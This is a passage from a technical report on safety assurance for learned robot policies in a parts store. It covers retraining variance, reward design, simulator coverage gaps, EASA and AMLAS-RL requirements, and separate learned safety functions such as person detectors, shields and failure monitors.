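Retraining on unchanged data can make a failure disappear by chance. Cowling trained two policies on the same 100 demonstrations with different seeds. One succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in none of 20. Even when the same policy was tested twice on the same ten positions, the number of successes differed by two on average. The variation is usually smaller in simulation. In *WorldToken* (2026), the success rates of two policies trained the same way typically differed by less than 2% of their average, but in one of 25 pairs the difference was almost 25%.

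The number of policies *k* that the company needs in each group is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{15.7\left(\sigma^2 + p(1-p)/n\right)}{\Delta^2}$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true failure rate across retrainings, *p* is the average failure rate, *n* is the number of test runs per policy, and Δ is the difference the company wants to detect. The factor 15.7 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

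Suppose removing the flagged demonstrations would halve the breach rate from 20% to 10%, σ is 5 percentage points, and each policy gets 100 runs. The formula gives 15.7 × (0.0025 + 0.1275/100)/0.01, or about six policies per group. With so few policies, the company also has to allow for uncertainty in σ, which raises the number to seven. Seven corrected policies and seven controls need 1,400 runs, or about 16 hours at 40 seconds each. A third group, trained after removing demonstrations at random, would add eight hours.

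If the company instead trained one policy of each kind, it would see a drop of 10 points or more about 13% of the time even if the removal had no effect. More runs of those two policies wouldn't solve the problem, because they would reduce only the second term in the brackets. The company should estimate σ from its own controls. In the comparison by Jeong and colleagues, the standard deviation of success between training seeds ranged from 0.2 to 8.6 points, and at 8.6 the company would need about 15 policies in each group.

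### Where tracing fails

Computing the scores is practical for local data. ATHENA took 25.7 GPU-hours to score about 560,000 recorded moments, and its compute time grew roughly in proportion to the amount of data. At that rate, the store's 3.6 million frames would take about 165 GPU-hours, and a 10,000-hour pool would take about 50,000 GPU-hours. Xu and colleagues also warn that influence estimates from fine-tuning may not carry over to pretraining.

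Accuracy is a bigger concern. Most of these methods add up the effects of individual demonstrations and ignore how demonstrations interact. If two operators recorded the same bad movement and either recording is enough to teach it, removing only one changes nothing, so both may look harmless. More exact mathematics doesn't necessarily help. When Jeong and colleagues replaced an approximation in PICKER with the exact gradient term, success fell from 35.3% to 31.3%.

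Attribution ranks demonstrations even when none is at fault. If nobody recorded a gloved hand in that shelf, the top-ranked demonstrations will probably be good examples of reaching into it. Removing them might reduce the breaches only by making the arm worse at its job, so the company should also track how often it moves boxes successfully. If the blinded reviewer finds nothing wrong with the flagged recordings, the next step is to look for a situation missing from the demonstrations, record it and see whether adding it fixes the failure.

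The company can't calculate an attribution score for a recording it doesn't have. These methods therefore divide responsibility for a fine-tuned VLA's behaviour among the local demonstrations, even if the behaviour came from the pool or the web data. To check for this, the company can run the original downloaded model, without fine-tuning, in the reproduced scene. If the arm already swings towards the hand, the local demonstrations didn't introduce the behaviour, and fine-tuning on them didn't remove it. A supplier that won't disclose its data could still run the attribution itself and report the results, if the contract requires it.

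### Evidence of cause or a lead?

Engineers can use the ranking to decide which demonstrations to investigate, but it only predicts what would happen if the company removed them, and the prediction is often poor. The retraining comparison is evidence of cause because the company changes only the data and measures the result. It supports the claim that these demonstrations raise the breach rate of policies trained in this way.

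Retraining without the flagged demonstrations can't show what caused the near miss itself. In the example, policies trained without them still break the rule in 10% of the reproduced encounters, so the near miss might have happened anyway. Knowing how the demonstrations affect that rate is enough for preventing the next accident, which EASA gives as the purpose of an official safety investigation. A court deciding whether one operator's recording caused an injury would need more than these methods can provide.

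## Assuring policies trained by reinforcement learning

Tracing a failure to particular demonstrations requires a fixed set of demonstrations, but in reinforcement learning the policy produces its own data by acting. In Issue 02, EASA describes reinforcement learning as a method that gives an agent an environment to "practise" in. The agent receives positive or negative rewards for the effects of its actions, and the training process adjusts the model to increase those rewards.

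Suppose the parts-store company mounts its arm on a four-legged base that can climb the steps to the loading bay. The supplier trained the base's walking controller in a simulator, without demonstrations, so an assessor who asks for the training data will receive the simulator, some settings and a log.

### Why there is no data set to inspect

When a policy learns from demonstrations, the training loss is an average over a set that somebody recorded beforehand. Reinforcement learning instead maximises the expected total reward:

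$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\nu}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta(\tau\mid\xi)}\left[\sum_{t} r(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Here ξ stands for the conditions of one attempt, such as the floor's friction, which the software draws at random from a distribution ν. The reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is *r*. An attempt τ has the probability

$$p_\theta(\tau\mid\xi) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,P_\xi(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

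where *P* is the simulator's rule for what happens next. The network's parameters θ affect the probability of the data, so every training update changes the data that follow. An early version of the walking controller falls within a second or two and fills the log with falls. A later version rarely falls, so it hardly ever practises recovering from an awkward posture.

The formulas also show that an assessor can examine the simulator, the ranges in ν and the reward before training, because all three already exist as files. The assessor can also examine the log, which records the attempts, and the developer has to decide when to stop.

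### Requirements that replace those on a data set

The company could write a requirement for each of these in the same form as its data quality requirements. The numbers are invented.

| Object | Property | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | Accuracy | In at least 95% of matched runs, the simulated base shall stop within 5 cm of where the real one stops. |
| Ranges of variation | Completeness | For every parameter in the ODD, training shall sample the whole declared range and a stated margin beyond it. |
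| Reward | Correctness | A run that breaks the half-metre rule shall always score lower than an otherwise identical run that keeps it. |
| Logged experience | Traceability | For every attempt, the log shall give the versions of the policy, environment and reward, the conditions drawn, the random seed, the score for each part of the reward and the reason the attempt ended. |
| Stopping rule | Independence | The developer shall write the rule before training starts and shall not use results from the verification cases in it. |

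The environment needs more than one version number. *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026) divides it into a core that receives actions and returns observations and rewards, a simulator underneath, and an adapter that translates between the simulator and the agent. If the adapter mixes up degrees and radians, the policy will learn from wrong data even though the simulated physics is right. Some developers use a curriculum, which starts with easy conditions and adds harder ones, so their logs have to show when each range of conditions applied.

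The reward needs the closest review because it determines when a policy gains by risking a breach of a rule. Suppose the arm's policy receives 1 for each box delivered and loses *c* for each breach of the half-metre rule. Cutting past somebody's hand saves time worth 0.05 of a box and causes a breach with probability *p*, so the policy gains from the shortcut whenever *pc* is less than 0.05. If *c* is 5, it gains from every such shortcut with a risk below 1%. Deterring a shortcut with a risk of 1 in 100,000 would require a penalty above 5,000, and a policy trained with such a penalty may learn to stay still.

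Alternatively, developers can keep breaches out of the reward and set a separate limit on their expected number, an approach called a constrained Markov decision process. An assessor can then read the limit directly from the settings, but training may not produce a policy that meets it, and the limit applies only to conditions in the training environment.

Sometimes a language model writes the reward. *RDA* (2026) compares two methods in which GPT-5 writes the reward as program code and revises it based on the results. The older method, Eureka, bases its revisions only on the mean, minimum and maximum of each part of the reward, while RDA also uses images of the robot's attempts. If the reward doesn't include distance from people, Eureka's statistics can't show that the robot came too close to someone. The company should keep the prompt, the name of the language model and every revision,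 and have a person approve the final code.

The stopping rule matters because developers tend to stop when the results look good. *RL-STPA* (2026) describes a hazard analysis in which engineers look for unsafe actions, change the training to prevent them and repeat the analysis until the policy meets the safety criteria. The paper demonstrates the method on a drone that navigates and lands. Repeating the analysis is a sensible way to improve a policy, but the last result is weak evidence that the policy is safe. If every version breaks a rule in 2% of encounters on average, each has a 13% chance of getting through 100 encounters without a breach. After ten versions, there is a 76% chance that at least one has passed. The company therefore needs to test the version it intends to install on fresh cases.

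### A walking controller on a slippery floor

Suppose the supplier varied the friction coefficient from 0.4 to 1.0 during training, but the painted floor of the loading bay, covered in cardboard dust, has a coefficient of 0.3.

If a leg pushes along its own length, its foot slips when the tangent of the leg's angle from the vertical exceeds the friction coefficient. The largest angle without slipping is 21.8 degrees at a coefficient of 0.4 and 16.7 degrees at 0.3. A controller that learned to push off at 19 degrees would never have slipped in training, so the reward would not have favored shorter steps. In the loading bay, its feet would slip whenever it pushed off at that angle, possibly while it held a 15-kilogram box overhead.

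Somebody could have found the gap in a minute by comparing the friction range in the settings file with the floor-friction row of the ODD, provided that the company had measured its floors and included such a row. The training curves wouldn't have revealed the gap, and neither would a simulated test that drew its floors from the same range, since the controller could pass every run.

The friction range in the settings file can differ from the range the simulator applies. Friction depends on both surfaces, and some simulators average the two coefficients while others use the larger one. If the foot's coefficient is fixed at 0.8, a floor range of 0.4 to 1.0 gives an effective range of 0.6 to 0.9 when the simulator averages and 0.8 to 1.0 when it uses the larger value. The log should therefore record the friction that the simulator applied.

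The controller's two billion training steps, which the supplier might cite, were all on floors with a friction of at least 0.4. At 50 steps a second, they amount to about 463 days of walking, or two million attempts of 20 seconds each. Running the simulator for longer would add more floors between 0.4 and 1.0 but none at 0.3.

The number of different floors may also be much smaller than two million. Developers commonly simulate thousands of robots in parallel. If the software draws the friction once for each of 4,096 robots and never changes it, the two billion steps contain only 4,096 floors. Suppose the dangerous combination is friction in the lowest tenth of its range, load in the highest tenth and slope in the steepest tenth. If the software draws all three independently and only once per robot, about four robots will experience the combination. If it redraws them for each attempt, about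 2,000 attempts will include the combination.

Most of those steps also came from earlier versions of the controller, which training has since replaced. If the training process updates the network after every 24 steps by each robot, one batch contains 98,304 steps, or about 33 minutes of walking. The last batch came from the version before the final update, so the finished controller hasn't walked yet when training ends. The earlier experience shaped it, but evidence about its behaviour has to come from new runs with the parameters frozen.

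The supplier could extend the friction range down to 0.2, retrain, and test the frozen controller at each of several fixed friction values. But a controller that can't estimate how slippery the floor is may then take short, slow steps everywhere. The company might prefer to keep the faster controller, exclude the loading bay from the ODD, and have the robot hand over its boxes at the top of the steps.

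### AMLAS adapted to reinforcement learning

In *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at York adapt AMLAS to reinforcement learning and call the result AMLAS-RL. They keep all six stages and leave the first unchanged. In the second stage, the requirements on the learned component overlap more with those on the whole system than in AMLAS, because it is hard to judge whether a single action is safe without knowing what follows it.

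The third stage changes most because the developer's requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance now apply to whatever generates the situations the robot trains on. A simulator has to reproduce real dynamics (accuracy) and cover the operating environment (completeness). The simulated sensor data should match what the robot's sensors will produce in use (relevance), and training should revisit situations often enough (balance).

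The stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead of three data sets. An independent team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers. In the later stages, the development log must include the reward function, and the log of erroneous behaviour must cover sequences of situations.

The worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal before its energy runs out, which happens after 250 timesteps. Its surroundings contain one obstacle and eight unsafe zones, all placed at random. The vehicle must reach the goal with a probability of at least 0.6, spend no more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones, and hit the obstacle with a probability of at most 0.1. The verification team ran 500 random trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle. It used another 5,000 trials to build a simplified mathematical model, whose probabilities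 it could calculate.

| Measure | Requirement | Random trials | Trials starting near the obstacle | Mathematical model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones | 20 (limit for each mission) | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle met the requirements in the random trials but failed two of them near the obstacle, so Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third stage. Targeted tests are valuable because random placement rarely starts the vehicle in the difficult position.

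These results are weaker evidence than the table suggests. The margin of error on 60.8% is about 4 percentage points with 500 trials, so the true success rate could well be below 60%. The 57.6% near the obstacle has a margin of about 6 points, so it could also come from a vehicle that meets the requirement. The test for unsafe zones is too lenient because the requirement limits every mission to 20 timesteps in those zones, but the team compared that limit with the average across missions. If half the missions spent no timesteps there and the other half spent 31, the average would be 15.5, yet half the missions would exceed the limit.

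The published reward formula has a sign error. It subtracts a cost from the reward but gives the cost of a collision as −10, so the formula as printed adds 10 to the reward when the vehicle hits the obstacle. The program presumably had the right sign, since the vehicle seldom collided, but an assessor who approved the reward from the written description could not have known that. The company should therefore assess the code that ran, and test it by scoring recorded runs with and without a collision.

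### EASA's provisions

Issue 02 leaves guidance on reinforcement learning to a later update, which EASA has drafted as Proposed Issue 03. According to mefby, assurance there depends on whether the "training data, scenarios or knowledge base" are correct, complete and representative, and on evidence that the model generalises. For a policy that learns by acting, scenarios presumably take the place of data, in which case a simulator's ranges and starting situations would need the same justification as a set of recordings.

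Some of the draft's structure is visible in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which concerns small collision-avoidance networks whose every error engineers store in a lookup table. It matches some of Issue 02's objectives with their successors:

| Issue 02 | Proposed Issue 03 |
|---|---|
| LM-04, generalisation bounds | S-LM-06 before testing, SU-LM-14 from test results |
| LM-10, tests against requirements | SU-LM-11 |
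| LM-16 and IMP-12, completeness | SUR-DA-14 and SURK-DA-15 |

The letters at the front appear to show which of the supervised, unsupervised, reinforcement and knowledge-based techniques an objective covers. If so, the two completeness objectives apply to the walking controller, but the listed objectives on generalisation bounds and requirements-based tests do not. That wouldn't exempt the supplier from testing, because the comparison covers only objectives relevant to Safety Nets, and reinforcement learning may have its own equivalent objectives.

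The supplier can prepare before the numbering is final. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA states that a machine-learning model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. An applicant with versioned environments, justified ranges and a readable reward would probably have most of what an objective based on that principle could require.

### Demonstrations first, then reinforcement learning

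Many robot policies now combine both kinds of training. RECAP, for instance, learns from demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and an expert's corrections. For the parts store, the company would need to log these three sources separately, because a correction shows what a person thought the robot should do, while an unaided attempt shows only what an earlier version of the policy did.

RECAP also labels data differently, by judging each action against an expected result, which in such methods usually comes from another network. Suppose that network expects moving a box to take 40 seconds, and the arm finishes in 38 by swinging past a worker at 30 centimetres. Unless the reward includes distance from people, training will label the swing as a good action. The company should treat the second network as an automatic labeller and have people check a sample of its labels, especially those from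 encounters with people.

A policy that has become faster also needs a new safety check. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, an arm that learns to move at 1 metre per second instead of 0.5 needs about 45 centimetres to stop instead of 16. The operators' demonstrations may all have kept a distance that was safe at the slower speed but is too short at the higher one. After reinforcement learning, the count of demonstrations for the 81 combinations of a hand in a shelf is still correct, but it's weaker evidence about the policy.

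Developers can limit how far the policy strays from its demonstrations by penalising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a movement had probability *q* before reinforcement learning and *p* afterwards, the divergence for the choice between this movement and all others is

$$p\ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

A limit of 0.02 for each decision still allows the probability of a dangerous movement to rise from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 250. The penalty helps to preserve common behaviour, but the company can't use it as evidence that dangerous movements have stayed rare.

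### Learning in service and separately approved updates

EASA doesn't accept learning in service under Issue 02, so the robot can't adjust its own weights overnight, even if the adjustments would usually help. If it did, people in the aisles the next day would be working beside a robot whose new policy the company hadn't tested.

A drawback of this rule is that a frozen policy repeats a known mistake until the company approves a replacement, and it can't update its weights when a floor becomes slippery. It can still respond to sensor readings. For example, a walking controller that receives the last two seconds of joint readings may shorten its steps after a slip, and the company can test that response before approval.

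The company can also collect experience in use without letting the robot learn from it immediately. For each update, the company would:

1. Copy the robot's logs to a separate system, remove all test runs, and freeze the selection with a content hash.
2. Check the new experience against the ODD, the reward and the requirements for labels.
3. Train a new version away from the robot and freeze it.
4. Test it on fresh cases against the original safety limits, with extra tests where its movements differ most from the old version's.
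5. Have someone outside the development team approve it, and keep the old version ready to restore.

The original limits matter in the fourth step because, if the company only required each monthly version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, the failure rate could rise by 12 points in a year while every version met the requirement. Testing also limits how often the company can update the policy. The 18,400 trials for a general failure rate take one arm about 205 hours, which is more than the 168 hours in a week, so one arm could not complete them for a weekly update.

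Data collected in use has its own bias, because people adapt to the robot. If workers learn to step back whenever the arm swings out, the logs will contain few breaches, and a policy trained on them may learn to keep moving because people got out of the way. It could then hit a visitor who doesn't step back. The company should mark the runs in which a person moved to avoid the robot and count them as failures in the reward.

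Proposed Issue 03 also allows what mefby calls "shadow operations", in which a system runs to gather real-world data. In the store, the new policy could receive live camera images while the old one controls the arm. The company would learn where the two policies disagree, but not what would happen if the new one controlled the arm, because each new image would still depend on the old policy's movements. Shadow runs can therefore help the company choose test cases, but they don't replace physical tests.

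An approval may also become invalid even though no weights have changed. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes continuous assurance cases, which connect each safety claim to its evidence and assumptions and let evidence from operation strengthen or invalidate the claim. Principled rules for this have yet to be developed, but the company can apply the idea to its floor now. It could approve the walking controller only for floors with a friction of at least 0.4, and measure the aisles every month and after any change of cleaning product. If a new polish lowered the reading to 0.35, the base would have to stay off that floor until the company cleaned it or tested a new controller.

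## Assuring a narrow learned safety function instead of the whole policy

The parts-store company has to run another round of tests for each new version of the policy, because its safety claim depends on the policy itself. The company could instead make no safety claim for the policy and rely on a separate safety function, meaning a function whose failure would directly raise the risk of injury. The policy would still propose every movement, but a much smaller component could slow or stop the arm.

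The simplest such component is a limiter, which caps the arm's speed and keeps the gripper and its load inside a permitted space. It needs no training data because ordinary code can compare joint readings with fixed limits, and an assessor can read that code. A person detector, which stops the arm when somebody comes too close, probably has to be learned if it must tell a person from a trolley. The company could also add a learned monitor that alerts a person when the input looks unfamiliar or the policy seems to be failing.

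The limiter shortens the distance at which the detector has to react to a person. Suppose somebody walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres a second, and the arm must have stopped before the gap closes to half a metre. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, an arm moving at half a metre a second stops in 0.45 seconds and covers 16 centimetres. The person covers 72 centimetres in that time, so the detector has to react when the person is about 1.4 metres away. If the arm moves at one metre a second, this distance grows to about 2.1 metres.

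### A person detector's data

Suppose the company fixes the detector's cameras to a mast on the robot's base. The detector answers one question, whether any part of a person is inside a zone around the arm. Six parameters with four levels each could describe the pictures that contain a person:

| Parameter | Levels |
|---|---|
| Distance from the camera | Up to 1 m, 1 to 2 m, 2 to 3 m, 3 to 4 m |
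| Part of the person in the aisle | Whole body upright, whole body crouching, upper body, forearm |
| Share of that part hidden | None, up to a quarter, up to half, up to three quarters |
| Clothing | Bare arms, dark, bright, reflective |
| Light | Four equal bands from 300 to 800 lux |
| Background | Empty aisle, full shelf, half-empty shelf, film-wrapped stock |

These make 4⁶, or 4,096, cells, compared with almost 9.8 million for the whole policy. Ten pictures per cell would be 40,960 pictures. If staff can stage and label one every ten seconds, they need about 114 hours. The company also needs pictures without people, including some of coats on hooks and other things the detector might mistake for a person.

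The detector's data is also easier to label than a policy's. Someone can measure whether a hand was inside the zone, whereas there may be many good ways to move a box. The detector's errors also don't compound the way a policy's do, so the company can test it on stored, labelled images.

The table shows what the company could achieve with a detector trained from scratch:

| Requirement | Can the detector meet it? | Reason |
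|---|---|---|
| EASA: operating conditions and data requirements (DA-03, DA-04) | Yes | The company can write both before taking any pictures. |
| EASA: collection, labelling and preparation (DM-01 to DM-05) | Yes | It controls every step. |
| EASA: allocation and verification (DM-06, DM-07) | Yes | It can reserve people and aisles for testing, and count the pictures in every cell. |
| EASA: bound from model complexity (LM-04) | No | A typical detector has millions of weights and far fewer pictures. |
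| EASA: bound from test data (LM-04) | Yes | It can record enough independent encounters. |
| AMLAS: relevance | Yes | The pictures come from the same cameras in the same positions. |
| AMLAS: completeness and balance | Yes | It can fill empty cells and adjust the mix of people and clothing. |
| AMLAS: accuracy | Yes | It can measure distances and have two people check each label. |

SMIRK's developers completed AMLAS for a pedestrian detector of this kind, though only in simulation. If the company started from a pretrained network to save work, it would again face some of the problems of a backbone that nobody can audit.

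### How reliable the detector has to be

The safety target stays the same even though the data task is smaller. If the company makes no safety claim for the policy, the detector alone has to keep breaches of the half-metre rule below one in 100,000 encounters, and showing that it does still takes about 300,000 encounters without a miss. The company can collect these without moving the arm. Twenty cameras that each see 500 people pass in a day would record 300,000 encounters in a month, although they wouldn't be fully independent because the same few dozen colleagues would appear repeatedly. The results remain valid when the company replaces the policy, unless the new policy more often holds a box in front of the detector's cameras.

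Multiplying the failure rates from two weaker claims instead works only if the failures are independent. If the policy broke the rule in 1% of encounters and the detector missed one person in 1,000, the combined rate would then be one in 100,000. But suppose 1% of encounters take place in dim light beside reflective film, where the policy always breaks the rule and the detector misses 10% of people, and neither fails anywhere else. Each component still has the same overall failure rate, but both fail together in one encounter in 1,000, which is a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplying. A detector that uses a different kind of sensor from the policy would reduce this risk.

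For cars, *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes pairing a hard-to-verify AI component with a simpler monitor that detects its failures and triggers a safe state. In its example, the AI performs a function at level D, the strictest in the car industry's safety standard, and the monitor can be verified to the lower level B. The standard allows two independent level-B elements to share a level-D requirement. A robot policy without a safety claim can't meet any share of the requirement, so its monitor would have to meet all of it.

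### Aviation's collision-avoidance networks

Aviation researchers have studied a neural network guarded by a conventional component. ACAS Xu advises drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its tables of advice take up over two gigabytes, too much for older aircraft computers. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) describes a replacement made of 45 neural networks, which needs about three megabytes but comes with no proof that the aircraft will never collide.

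*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* adds a guard to two simplified systems, one for turning and one for climbing or descending. The developers ran the networks at every grid point of the original tables. Wherever a network gave the wrong advice, they stored the right advice in a small lookup table. In operation, the system checks this table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

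The turning system has 40 networks and about 2.15 million grid points. The networks were right at 99.65% of these points, so the lookup table needs only about 7,500 entries and the system needs less than five megabytes. The vertical system was right at 97.77% of its points and needs about 223 megabytes, nearly all for the lookup table.

This design meets EASA's objective on generalisation bounds without statistics, because the developers checked every input that the system accepts. For the same reason, they could train and test on the same data. The guarantee is limited, because the system rounds each real situation to the nearest grid point, and agreement with the original table doesn't prove that the table's advice is always safe. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* verified whole regions between grid points for an earlier design, but only with the aircraft's speeds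 fixed.

A robot resembles the aviation case only where it has few inputs and someone already knows the right output. A 64-by-64-pixel image with 256 shades of grey has about 10<sup>9,864</sup> possible versions, and nobody has a table of the correct movement for each. The limiter is a much closer match. If it had four inputs, such as speed, distance, load length and mass, at 100 levels each, the company could check all 100 million combinations against the braking formula. But a few lines of code can calculate that formula directly, so the aviation precedent fits best where the robot doesn't need a neural network.

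### Putting a small network between the model and the motors

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) extends formal checking to robots with large models by splitting the policy in two. A large model interprets the image and the instruction, then sends a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives readings such as distances to obstacles and chooses the action.

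Verification software then looks for sensor readings at which the small network chooses a safe action regardless of the numbers the large model sends. For those readings, the safety result doesn't depend on the large model's training data, and even a hallucination can't cause a forbidden action. For the remaining readings, a program called a shield checks each action and replaces unsafe ones.

In a simulated indoor navigation task with an off-the-shelf VLA, the software certified 91.2% of the possible inputs. The shield reduced the share of runs with a safety rule violation from 2.7% to zero, but it also lowered the success rate from 80.1% to 68.2%. On a real wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues recorded no collisions in 18 shielded runs, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without the shield. With only 18 runs, the true collision rate with the shield could still be as high as 15%, at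 95% confidence.

An assessor would also need to check how much the certificate covers. The verification method aims for at most 0.5% of the certified region to be unsafe, so that region may still contain errors. The indoor robot measured distances along 11 rays across 180 degrees. One metre away, neighbouring rays are about 31 centimetres apart, so a forearm could fit between them. The parts-store company would need more rays, which would make verification harder. All the experiments were also navigation tasks in which the robot chose among three or four movements, whereas an arm with a box moves several joints continuously.

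### Monitors that learn from failures

*SAFE* (2025) reads a VLA's internal features while it works to predict whether the attempt will fail. The paper trains small networks on successful and failed runs of several tasks, then tests them on tasks left out of training. It reports ROC-AUC, the chance that a failed run gets a higher warning score than a successful one. Guessing would give 50%. The table shows averages from simulated tests with up to four combinations of model and benchmark.

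| Monitor | What it uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simpler version | The policy's internal features | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| SAFE, version with memory | The same features over time | 82.3% | 77.0% |
| Nearest neighbours (cosine distance) | Distance to features from earlier runs | 81.3% | 73.9% |
| LogpZO | A learned model of familiar features | 79.7% | 71.0% |
| RND | Another learned measure of unfamiliarity | 74.6% | 66.0% |
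| STAC | Disagreement between successive plans | 63.5% | 65.1% |

SAFE's simpler version also scored best on a real arm, in an experiment with 13 tasks and 780 runs. These monitors could help staff notice a struggling robot, but a score of 78% is far too low to support a claim about injuries, because it means the monitor ranks the two runs wrongly in 22% of pairs. The score also uses the highest warning from the entire run, so a warning that comes after the arm has hit somebody can count as a correct detection.

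The alarm threshold is set by conformal prediction, which, under its assumptions, limits the share of successful runs that trigger an alarm. At 500 moves a day, a 5% limit would allow up to about 25 false alarms. The method gives no guarantee about the share of failures that the monitor misses. SAFE's training data also counts a run as a failure only if the robot doesn't finish the task, so a run in which the arm swings a box past somebody's hand and then delivers it would be labeled a success.

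For a monitor of this kind, the company has to show separately that the recorded failures cover the kinds it wants to detect, that people labelled them correctly, and that the test runs are separate from the training runs. Failures are harder to collect when the policy is good. If it fails in 1% of moves, collecting 30 failures takes about 3,000 moves, or 33 hours. An update to the policy can change both its failures and its internal features, so the company may have to collect new runs and retrain the monitor each time. A person detector with its own camera largely avoids these problems.

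### Hazards that remain

Even a perfect person detector would not prevent every injury. A 15-kilogram box that slips from the gripper at a height of 1.8 metres hits the floor in about 0.6 seconds, whether or not the arm has stopped, and hard braking could shake the box loose. The robot could also deliver a carton with an open knife on top, or a part still hot from a machine, and injure the person who picks it up later, when the arm is several metres away.

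Slow actions can be just as harmful. The arm could stay below the speed limit and away from people and still leave a heavy box hanging over the edge of a shelf, or gradually block a fire exit with cartons.

Stopping can create danger. An arm that stops while pressing somebody's wrist against a rack may keep the wrist trapped. The problem is more basic for walking robots. Machine safety usually treats removing power as safe, but a walking robot falls over without power, as Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*.

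They surrounded a humanoid's work area with a light curtain and a safety-rated controller, which sends a stop command by radio. Established methods can assess this equipment until the command leaves the controller. After that, safety depends on the robot's balancing software, for which no certified solution exists. If the store's four-legged base had to stop on the steps with a box overhead, the company would still need evidence about the learned walking controller.

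### Can more safety functions fill the gaps?

The natural reply is to add a function for each hazard:

| Hazard | Added function | What the function must know |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped load | Check the grip and keep people out from under the box | Mass, surface, slip and the positions of people |
| Box over a shelf edge | Measure the overhang before letting go | Shelf edge and centre of mass |
| Blocked exit | Forbid putting boxes down in marked areas | Robot's position on a map |
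| Sharp or hot object | Inspect the load before moving it | What counts as dangerous, from any angle |
| Trapped wrist | Release pressure in a safe direction | Contact force and the position of the wrist |

This approach can handle a fair number of hazards. A map of forbidden areas is simple, and force sensors or a thermal camera can measure some hazards directly. If five functions worked separately and each had six parameters at four levels, the company would have 20,480 cells to cover, which is still a tiny fraction of the policy's total.

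However, the functions can interact. When a box starts to slip above a colleague, the detector would stop the robot, while the grip function may lower the box or move it away. Five functions form ten pairs, and each possible conflict needs a rule. If all 30 parameters could interact, there would be 4³⁰ combinations, more than a billion billion. False alarms also add up. If each of the five functions stopped 1% of moves unnecessarily, together they would interrupt almost 5%, or about 25 moves a day.

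The approach works best for functions that check a physical quantity, such as distance, force or temperature. A function that must recognise what an object is for, or judge whether the requested action makes sense, needs much of the understanding that the company wanted from the policy. Corsi and colleagues reach the same limit with a glass placed near the edge of a table, which their system can't identify as a hazard from distance readings. A company that tries to cover such cases ends up specifying the whole task again as a list of exceptions.

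Restricting the robot's job is often cheaper than adding another function. The company could keep heavy boxes below waist height, send film-wrapped stock to human staff, and have cartons checked for knives before they enter the robot's area. These rules would give up some of the policy's flexibility, but an assessor can check them without knowing how the policy was trained.

### Standards for learned safety functions

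Standards bodies have described this division of work but were still writing the requirements for it in mid-2026. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), the technical report TR 5469, describes properties, risks and available methods for both AI inside a safety function and conventional functions that guard an AI system. An earlier report on machine learning in machinery does not cover the detector, because it excludes safety-related sensors that use AI, according to AI Standards Hub (2021).

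ISO/IEC TS 22440, the planned successor to TR 5469, has three parts, covering requirements, guidance and examples. According to the project page for Part 1, DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, its requirements will cover both arrangements, and developers should use it together with existing safety standards. In May 2026, *IEC TC 65* (Belliardi, 2026) still listed all three parts as in progress, along with a new edition of IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, had closed in April. At the end of June, the consultancy Reynolds & Moore (2026) was still basing its training on a draft.

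The numerical targets are another obstacle. If the detector misses one person in 100,000 encounters and the robot has 100 encounters a day, it will miss one person every 1,000 days on average, or about 4 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. That is more than 8,000 times the dangerous failure rate of the safety controller and its input and output modules in a Siemens reference design that Ding and colleagues cite, which is 5 × 10⁻⁹ an hour. The comparison is rough, since the Siemens figure counts equipment faults and not every missed person would be hurt.

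For now, the company could base its formal safety claim on a conventional laser scanner and safety controller, and add the learned detector as an extra layer that the claim doesn't rely on. Ding and colleagues treat their robot's onboard obstacle detection this way. A scanner that can't tell a person from a trolley will stop the arm more often, so the company should measure those interruptions in its own aisles before deciding whether a certified learned detector is worth the effort.
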